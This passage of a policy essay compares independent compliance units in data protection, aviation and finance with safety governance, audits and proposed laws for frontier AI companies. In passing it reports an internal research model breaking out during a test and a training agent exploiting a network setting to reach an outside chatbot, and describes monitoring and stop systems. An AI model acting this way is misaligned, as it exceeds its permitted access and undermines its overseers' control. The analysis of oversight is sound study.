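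The data protection officer must cooperate with the regulator, acts as its contact point and may consult it on any matter. The GDPR also binds the officer to confidentiality, but guidelines from Europe's privacy regulators state that this does not prevent the officer from asking the regulator for advice. The three articles do not require the officer to report that management has ignored a warning. The guidelines recommend that a company record its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice, but this record stays in the company's files. They also state that officers are not personally responsible for the company's violations, whereas Braithwaite wanted a compliance director to be personally liable for failing to tell the regulator when management overrode a compliance recommendation.

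Regulators have fined companies whose data protection officers had conflicting roles. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments, and so had to check data processing that he or she was responsible for. In 2022 the Berlin authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an online retail group. The subsidiary's officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data on its behalf. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data.

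A regulator could see these conflicts on an organisation chart, but it is harder to find out whether managers listen to their officers. In 2023, 25 European authorities surveyed officers and their employers and received more than 17,000 responses. Most officers reported that they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do their work, but the authorities also found officers with too few resources, too little training or conflicting duties. The answers were self-reported and do not show how many unlawful uses of data the officers stopped.

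### The compliance function in the Digital Services Act

Of recent laws, Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring Braithwaite's compliance unit. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function that is independent of its operational departments and has enough authority, staff and money to do its work. The function monitors whether the company follows the Act and has identified and reduced the serious risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

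The company must appoint an independent senior manager as head of the function. The head reports directly to the management body, the company's top governing board, and cannot be removed without its approval. This protects the head from being dismissed by a product manager, but not by the board. The company must give the European Commission the head's name and contact details, so officials will notice when the head changes, but Article 41 does not require the company to explain why.

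The head of the compliance function "may raise concerns and warn" the management body about risks or violations. The function must also cooperate with the Commission and the national regulator, but Article 41 does not require anyone to tell either of them when the management body rejects a warning. A head who warned that a new recommendation system was dangerous and was overruled would have met the article's requirements even if no one outside the company knew.

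The Act's rules on outside auditors come closer to requiring an override report. Under Article 37, a platform must pay for an independent audit every year. If it declines to make a change the auditors recommend, it must explain why in writing, and regulators receive the explanation. Regulators therefore have a record of the auditors' advice but not of advice from the company's own compliance head, who probably knows more.

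The Digital Services Act is recent and compliance heads' warnings are private, so little public evidence shows how compliance functions operate under pressure. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data, not the independence of the company's compliance function.

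### Cosmetic compliance

The best-known criticism of such units takes its name from the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). US courts and regulators often treat a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance system. They can easily check whether it has a code of conduct, a hotline and a training course, but not whether these prevent violations. Krawiec argued that companies therefore have an incentive to buy these cheaply and carry on as before. If so, requiring compliance units by law could do harm, because it would reduce penalties without reducing misconduct.

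Boeing offers some support for this view. It could tell the expert panel how many employees had completed its safety training, but it did not measure whether they had become more competent. When the panel asked for data on whether Boeing's steps to support the certification unit were working, Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively checking. Muilenburg's reply about the survey has the same weakness, since the 97% figure measured whether people knew the procedure, not whether it prevented the pressure that 39% had felt. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022.

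However, the panel's findings suggest that the reorganisation was not purely cosmetic. It reduced the opportunities for retaliation, though it left the most important ones in place. Krawiec's argument also concerns incentives, which depend partly on how closely the authorities look.

Two studies of companies in other industries support that point. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), they reported that most had put only parts of a compliance system in place, often half-heartedly, but that enforcement action by the regulator led to fuller systems. The survey measured compliance efforts as the companies described them, not violations.

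Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record were less likely to keep it, so self-policing is least effective for the companies that most need to change.

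### A comparison of Dutch financial firms

*Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2019) has the most detailed figures. It covers all 8,655 Dutch firms that sold or advised on products such as mortgages and insurance in 2010. These firms could join two kinds of industry body, and the state supervised one much more closely than the other.

The firms could join a self-regulatory organisation, an ordinary trade association, both or neither. They had founded the self-regulatory organisation themselves, but the Dutch financial regulator had delegated official tasks to it. It had a legal duty to report members that seriously broke the law or deliberately gave false information, which is rare for a private body that serves the companies it must report. The trade associations had no such duty.

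Every firm filled in a compulsory yearly questionnaire. The regulator's software combined the answers to find violations of 12 rules, and firms could not easily tell which answers would reveal a violation. The average firm broke about one rule. The researchers compared members with non-members, adjusting for differences in staff numbers, sales and products.

Members of the state-supervised body had about 10% fewer violations. Trade association members had no significant direct reduction, but they took 53% more voluntary steps to improve compliance, such as requesting an audit or attending training. Each extra step was associated with 5% fewer violations. Mendoza and colleagues concluded that self-regulation can work with much or little state involvement, but in different ways.

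The study's figures are better for the state-supervised body than that conclusion implies. The trade associations' benefit was about 2% fewer violations, all of it through the voluntary steps. When the researchers compared pairs of firms matched on every measured characteristic, association members took more voluntary steps but did not have significantly fewer violations. A matched comparison for the state-supervised body found 0.18 fewer violations per firm, a drop of nearly a fifth.

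Neither result proves that membership caused the difference. More than nine in ten firms belonged to the state-supervised body, which came with a discount on licence fees, so the few that stayed out were unusual and may have been less careful to begin with. The link held when the researchers controlled for each firm's violations in the previous year, but it did not hold among firms that started in 2010. The bodies were also outside the firms they influenced. The study therefore provides evidence on whether state supervision strengthens self-regulation, but only indirect evidence on whether a unit inside a company can resist pressure from its managers.

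### When the units held up and when they failed

The independence of compliance units depended more on who controlled their staff's careers than on where they sat in the organisation chart. Boeing's unit became more independent when the company moved it away from the design engineers, but it remained vulnerable where the engineers' managers could still influence its staff's pay, assignments and furloughs. The European officers with two jobs had a related problem, because an honest finding could count against their own work in the other role. Laws that forbid dismissal or open threats do little about either problem.

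Independence inside the company was also less effective when the regulator was weak. FAA staff told the expert panel of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An override report would not have helped much, because it would have gone to an agency whose managers had already sided with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed sending a copy to a union or public interest group to address this situation.

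A regulator can also fail to act because it lacks staff or urgency. The Department of Transportation OIG found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to combine certification work with oversight, and the panel heard that the FAA, like Boeing, was losing experienced staff. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, had urged the company before the first crash to halt production because exhausted staff and schedule pressure were endangering safety. After the second crash, he and his lawyers wrote to the FAA three times. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency took five months to arrange an interview and did so only after public pressure from Congress. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash, but the FAA could not have known that without investigating.

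Penalties have mostly been small compared with the money at stake. Boeing settled two FAA cases that alleged undue pressure on unit members for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. One airline's 2011 order for 230 Boeing 737s, most of them MAXs, was worth $22 billion. By the logic of the Kepone calculation, fines of that size would deter a company only if they led to worse consequences, such as a grounded fleet or a chief executive's dismissal. Boeing faced both only after the MAX crashes had killed people.

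The override report itself remains untested, because neither the two European laws nor the aviation statute requires one.

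## AI safety teams compared with an independent compliance unit

Safety teams at AI companies already do much of the work that Braithwaite assigned to a compliance unit. They check models against the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account. The main thing the teams lack is protection from the executives they warn.

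### Who tests, who advises and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company runs automated tests on every frontier model before release to check for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need special protections, they describe these in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate.

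The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Peters's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* reports that in 2024 OpenAI gave the committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that included the committee's power to halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. The committee can demand reports from executives, but it learns about each model mainly from the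 people whose decisions it reviews.

OpenAI also has a Chief Compliance Officer, the title closest to that of Braithwaite's director. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lists this officer among the people who may propose changes to it. The framework gives the officer no part in release decisions and no duty to report disagreements to a regulator.

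The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave one official, the responsible scaling officer, more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has. The officer and the chief executive jointly approved decisions on training and release, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about serious breaches. But from October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he helped judge models he had helped build. Belgian and German regulators have fined companies for giving data protection officers conflicting roles of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

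Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management. Its trustees own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of the directors. Under the 2025 policy, before Anthropic released a model that needed stronger safeguards, it had to show the board and the Trust its evidence on that model. But the trustees could not veto a release themselves, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

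The other three companies also keep these decisions inside management. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils of senior staff receive the evidence and approve the company's response when a model nears a danger threshold. Meta's 2025 framework leaves release decisions to a leadership team and commits the company to stop developing a model if it cannot control a catastrophic risk. xAI promised in 2025 to name an owner for each major risk, but was less specific about who would decide on a release.

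### The features compared

In the table, "public" means the company has published an answer, "absent" means its published rules contain no such protection, and "unknown" means those rules do not settle the question. The entries for the companies other than OpenAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Public: the advisory group reports to the chief executive, and a board committee can review decisions | Public: the officer decides with the chief executive and reports serious breaches to the board | Public at Google DeepMind (internal councils) and Meta (a leadership team); unknown at xAI |
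| Control of pay and budget | Budget public: the chief executive or a designee. Pay unknown | Budget public: the officer oversees resources. Pay unknown | Unknown |
| Protection from removal | Absent: leaders choose the group's members each year | Absent | Absent |
| Access to information | Public: the group receives test reports and can ask for more tests. A right to inspect without warning is absent | Public: the officer receives test reports. A right to inspect without warning is absent | Public in part: reviewers receive test results. Other rights unknown |
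| Power to stop a release | Absent for the advisory group; public for the board committee | Public: the officer shares the decision with the chief executive | Public at Google DeepMind and Meta, where senior managers hold it; unknown at xAI |
| Duty to tell a regulator of an override | Absent | Absent | Absent, although Google DeepMind aims to tell governments about some dangers it has not contained |

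The yearly appointments at OpenAI are a particular weakness, because leaders who dislike a member's advice can wait for the term to end and choose someone else instead of dismissing the member. Outsiders may also not notice when the advisory group's leader changes. In April 2025, a spokesperson told a reporter that the group had been working under a new leader for two months.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of this. It requires signatories to keep their risk management staff independent, give them adequate resources and reward them for estimating risk correctly, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, while Meta declined and must show that it complies with the law in some other way. The European Commission could not begin enforcing these standards until August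 2026. The code directly addresses the problem of pay at Boeing, but its wording is general and its effect will depend on what the Commission accepts as independence.

California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. It is also unclear how much of the advisory group's role the law protects. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. That document mentions the group's recommendations but leaves the details of decision-making authority to the separate *Preparedness Framework*.

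Neither set of rules requires developers to report an override. According to Kodama and Chen, developers must report serious incidents within days and send California a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If OpenAI's chief executive rejected the advisory group's recommendation and released a model that then caused no incident, the company would have nothing to report under the incident rules. Some employees might find out, because OpenAI lets staff ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. A regulator would then learn of the override only if one of them disclosed it.

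### The teams OpenAI dissolved

Management can also close a safety team. OpenAI has closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI since 2024, and may have closed a fourth that worked on release decisions.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI dissolved it and said it would integrate the work into its other research.

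OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. It closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research more independently. His colleagues moved to other teams.

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) reported that the company had confirmed the reassignments and described the change as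 a routine reorganisation.

None of these three teams decided whether a model was safe to release, so closing them did not remove the kind of check Braithwaite had in mind. The Preparedness team is a closer match. It assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and had divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, a spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

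The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different dangers. They disagree about whether there is still a team that considers all the dangers together, and outsiders have no official record to check. OpenAI had not named the executive in charge of this work before the dispute began. Braithwaite's notice of dismissal would have helped if it covered closing a unit as well as removing its director, because OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator what it had done and why.

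Reorganisation is not evidence of bad faith. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the Preparedness change, and a specialist in biological risk may achieve more working alongside the people who train the models. But each of the closed teams lasted only as long as management found it useful. The Safety Advisory Group has lasted longer, perhaps because OpenAI wrote it into the framework first published in December 2023 and would have to amend its published rules to remove the group.

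### Who stopped work in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, it paused all jobs in its research clusters that used frontier models and could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

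OpenAI had two reasons. One was the attack, although the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

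In the August announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we" slowed down, without naming a person or committee. Under the framework, the chief executive makes the final decision, subject to the board. Executives had been free to make the opposite choice a few months earlier, when two employees warned them about monitoring. OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, which is good evidence that its leaders became more willing to stop, but not that anyone else could have made them stop.

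Astra also exposed a gap in the rules that the safety staff were applying. OpenAI wrote the framework when it had no model at the Critical level, and stated in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached it. Eleven days later, it still described the update as future work and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Such a gap limits any internal unit, which can hardly hold managers to a rule they have not yet written.

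One of the August changes did give people below the top the power to stop work. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This power is similar to a quality inspector's authority over a single batch of drugs. It is narrower than the power to block a model's release, and it is shared with the research team, whose own work a pause would interrupt.

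An incident the next month showed that such a decision can still be slow. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the alert was the most urgent kind, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

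The company has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works even if researchers leave a stop function out of their own programs, because it acts on the computers that run the model. But most of the delay in September came before the order, while people were working out what had happened and what to do.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model, although no incident had prompted it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give Anthropic time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That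 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei also writes that "we" decided on the delay, which could mean the responsible scaling officer, the board and the Trust, or only a few executives. Either way, he supported the delay and announced it himself, so nobody had to impose it on him. A power to stop work matters most when the chief executive disagrees, and neither company has disclosed a case in 2026 in which safety staff or directors stopped a project against management's wishes.

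*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Most of these would put pressure on management from outside. The five do not include a protected internal unit with a duty to report overrides.

### OpenAI's new review steps

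On 18 November 2026 OpenAI set out a new procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The procedure divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI keeps the model cut off from the internet and monitors everything it does, because the company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The danger rises sharply when staff start using the model, because it can then reach the internet, OpenAI's internal messages and source code, and some of the company's infrastructure. Before allowing this, staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. They also replay records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Before release, OpenAI runs further tests,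 brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use.

The main change is that reviews now happen earlier. The *Preparedness Framework* focused on models OpenAI planned to release, although it also covered internal agents that were a substantial advance on earlier ones. Under the new procedure, the company must have evidence about a model before its staff start working with it.

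The procedure changes less about who decides. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" would allow staff to start using a model that the group has not reviewed. The group has the final say only on whether OpenAI publishes an account of a safety incident. Any employee can propose publication, and the group decides if people disagree. It can therefore overrule colleagues who want to keep an incident quiet, but it cannot block the release of a model.

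The reviews also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and it broke out during a test, before it would have reached either review. Protection at that stage depends on isolation and monitoring. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became a firm rule, and someone other than the research team judged the documents, it would add a check at the point where the attack began. OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

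### Researchers or police?

Many AI safety staff are researchers, and there is a reasonable case for keeping them inside development. Drugs have to be made properly even when a quality inspector can reject a bad batch. Amodei argues in his essay that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the company trains it and how well people can see what is happening inside it. Researchers influence both during training. A separate unit that checked the model only at the end might find a fault after months of expensive training, when executives would be least willing to start again.

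A separate unit also has trouble keeping its expertise current. The dangers change with each generation of models, which OpenAI cites as a reason that rigorous safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power. An inspector who left research two years ago might not know which questions to ask. Colleagues may also talk less freely to someone whose job is to catch them, as happened at Boeing.

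Researchers have bargaining power too, because the companies compete for them. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Braithwaite thought this kind of leverage would restrain chief executives, but it works best for practices that recruits can see from outside. It does little to stop a company from privately deciding to ignore a test result, and it would weaken if AI did more of the research.

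A company can keep its safety researchers in development and have other people do the checking. The Quality Assurance Units in drug-testing laboratories already work this way, and Google DeepMind does something similar with part of its testing. In its technical reports on the Gemini models, the company distinguishes the evaluations that developers use to improve a model from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs at important milestones. That group keeps its test questions secret from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that they cannot train the model to pass.

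This arrangement resolves much of the objection about expertise, since the checkers can be researchers themselves and could rotate between checking and development. However, someone who expects to rejoin a development team next year has a reason not to offend its leaders. The objection about timing is also weaker than it looks, because checkers can examine a model at several points during training, and OpenAI's monitoring teams already watch training runs as they happen.

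Evaluators who are separate from the developers can still depend on management. Google DeepMind's assurance group sends its results to a council of the company's senior staff. For the group to meet Braithwaite's standard, people outside the management line would have to set its pay and budget, and its head would need a duty to tell a regulator when the company released a model against the group's advice. Neither change would require moving safety researchers out of development.

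## Internal auditors, outside auditors and government evaluators

Google DeepMind separates some of the people who check its models from the people who build them, but the checkers still report to senior managers. Managers would find it harder to ignore someone who could take concerns to a higher authority. That person could be an internal auditor who answers to the board, an outside auditor, or a government evaluator.

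### Internal audit and the three lines

An internal audit function checks a company's risk management and reports to the board, not to the managers it audits. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, date the profession to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. People also use "internal audit" loosely for any check a company makes on itself, such as a safety test of one model, but an internal audit function in the strict sense examines whether the company's other checks work.

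Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the role of internal audit with the Three Lines Model, a widely used way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the operating staff who make and sell the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the risk, compliance and security specialists who help the operating staff but also monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in core operations and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

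OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line, since it reviews test results and advises the executives who decide. An internal auditor would report to the board on whether the group received complete results in time, whether executives followed its advice, and what happened when they did not. The auditor would not repeat the group's work.

Schuett argues that frontier developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk, and that they should adopt practices that other industries already use before inventing new ones. Internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices and receive reports from whistleblowers. They could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, which would help OpenAI's board committee because it now relies mainly on management for information.

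Schuett cites studies of other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. These are associations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett concedes that audits slow work down, that auditors can find only the faults they can recognise, and that senior management can capture them. Capture is a serious problem because nobody outside the company would hear of it, whereas Braithwaite's override report goes to the regulator.

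### Fitting an audit unit to an AI company

AI companies already pay specialist organisations to test particular models, and they obtain outside certification of their information security. But in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance as a whole, or whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. Their paper covers what an internal audit unit should examine, who should staff it, how often it should report and what it should have access to.

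Auditors who examine the model check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it behaves and whether its filters block harmful answers. These audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they require scarce specialists, can delay a release and soon go out of date as people find new ways around the filters. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. They would look for weaknesses such as OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in stopping a training job in September 2026, which a test of the model alone would miss.

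Audits of governance cost the least. They examine who may approve a release, how warnings reach the board and what controls apply when someone overrides a safeguard. Their findings also stay accurate longest, because companies change their decision-making procedures less often than their models. Such an audit could count how often executives had overruled the safety staff, a figure that no AI company publishes.

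An in-house audit team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm, but its independence is easier to doubt. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and can give them different levels of access.

How often to audit is harder to decide in AI than in most industries. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between reports. More frequent audits would take more of the safety staff's time. The paper therefore recommends different schedules for different subjects. Auditors could then review the board's procedures yearly and check safeguards much more often.

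An auditor can confirm that a procedure exists by reading policies and organisation charts, but learning whether staff follow it takes interviews, incident records and sometimes access to the company's code and system logs. Each extra person with that access increases the risk that a model could leak or be stolen. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work in a secure room or by giving them access for a limited time.

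### What European and Californian rules require

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring a third line. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs the code must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment, and how to organise them.

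The code therefore requires someone to give the board assurance, but it does not require a separate unit with the protections in Braithwaite's model. It also has no override report, so if the board reads a critical assessment and sides with the chief executive, Commitment 8 does not require anyone to tell the European Commission about the disagreement.

California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer's published framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries the framework out. The law does not specify those practices, so a developer could comply by explaining that a committee of its own executives reviews each model. SB 53 requires neither an independent unit nor an override report. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a transparency requirement when Wiener,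 its sponsor, expanded it in July 2025, and on internal structure the law requires little more than disclosure.

Disclosure can still have some force, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow what it publishes. A company that wrote an independent audit unit into its framework would have to keep the unit until it amended the framework, and it would have to publish its reasons for a major amendment.

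### Outside checks in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require two separate outside checks, one on whether a developer follows its framework and another on whether the framework is good enough.

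The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit of frontier developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, although the company could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor would also have to assess in the report whether the company had given real authority to the senior people responsible for the framework. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

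A company could pass this audit by perfectly following a weak framework. The bill therefore adds a second check for developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only employees use. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the verifier's judgement.

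The verifier would send a report to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about each recommendation. The verifier would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to send the opinion to the official within 30 days of receiving the report. Breaking these rules could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

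This routine procedure would serve much of the same purpose as an override report. If a company rejected a verifier's advice, the government would know within about a month, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

### The 72-hour duty

The bill has a faster procedure for emergencies. A verifier that finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a company that broke an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

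The duty works like an override report from outside the company, except that it is triggered by danger rather than disagreement. The verifier need not wait for managers to refuse a request, which could save days. But the 72 hours start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, and the threshold is high. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees complained about in 2026 would probably not have met that threshold, though a verifier might have listed it as a weakness in its next six-monthly report.

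Under the bill, a verifier that fails in its duties, including by staying silent, would only lose its licence, which is a milder penalty than the criminal one in Braithwaite's model. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill still relies on verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in force. Their comparison does not mention the 72-hour duty, so it does not show whether the updated bill keeps it. Obernolte, who sponsored the July version, has not yet formally joined the updated one.

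### The White House deadline

Developers may have outside auditors before Congress votes on any of this. In December 2026 the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire one by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord had set no dates. The companies have now committed to these:

| What each company promised | By when |
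|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
| A public timetable for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

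The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against, which is awkward, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies and the government have also not fully defined which "critical areas" the new controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Semafor.

Because the accord is still voluntary, a company could hire a sympathetic consultant for a narrow task on 31 December and say it had kept its promise. The White House task force told developers in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the December commitments do not require the auditor to report anything to the government. The deadlines still let outsiders check in January whether each company has an auditor, who it is and what it has been asked to examine.

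### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want the government to do the testing itself. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. Jacobs said in the announcement that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

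According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They would not need an override report because they would already work for the regulator.

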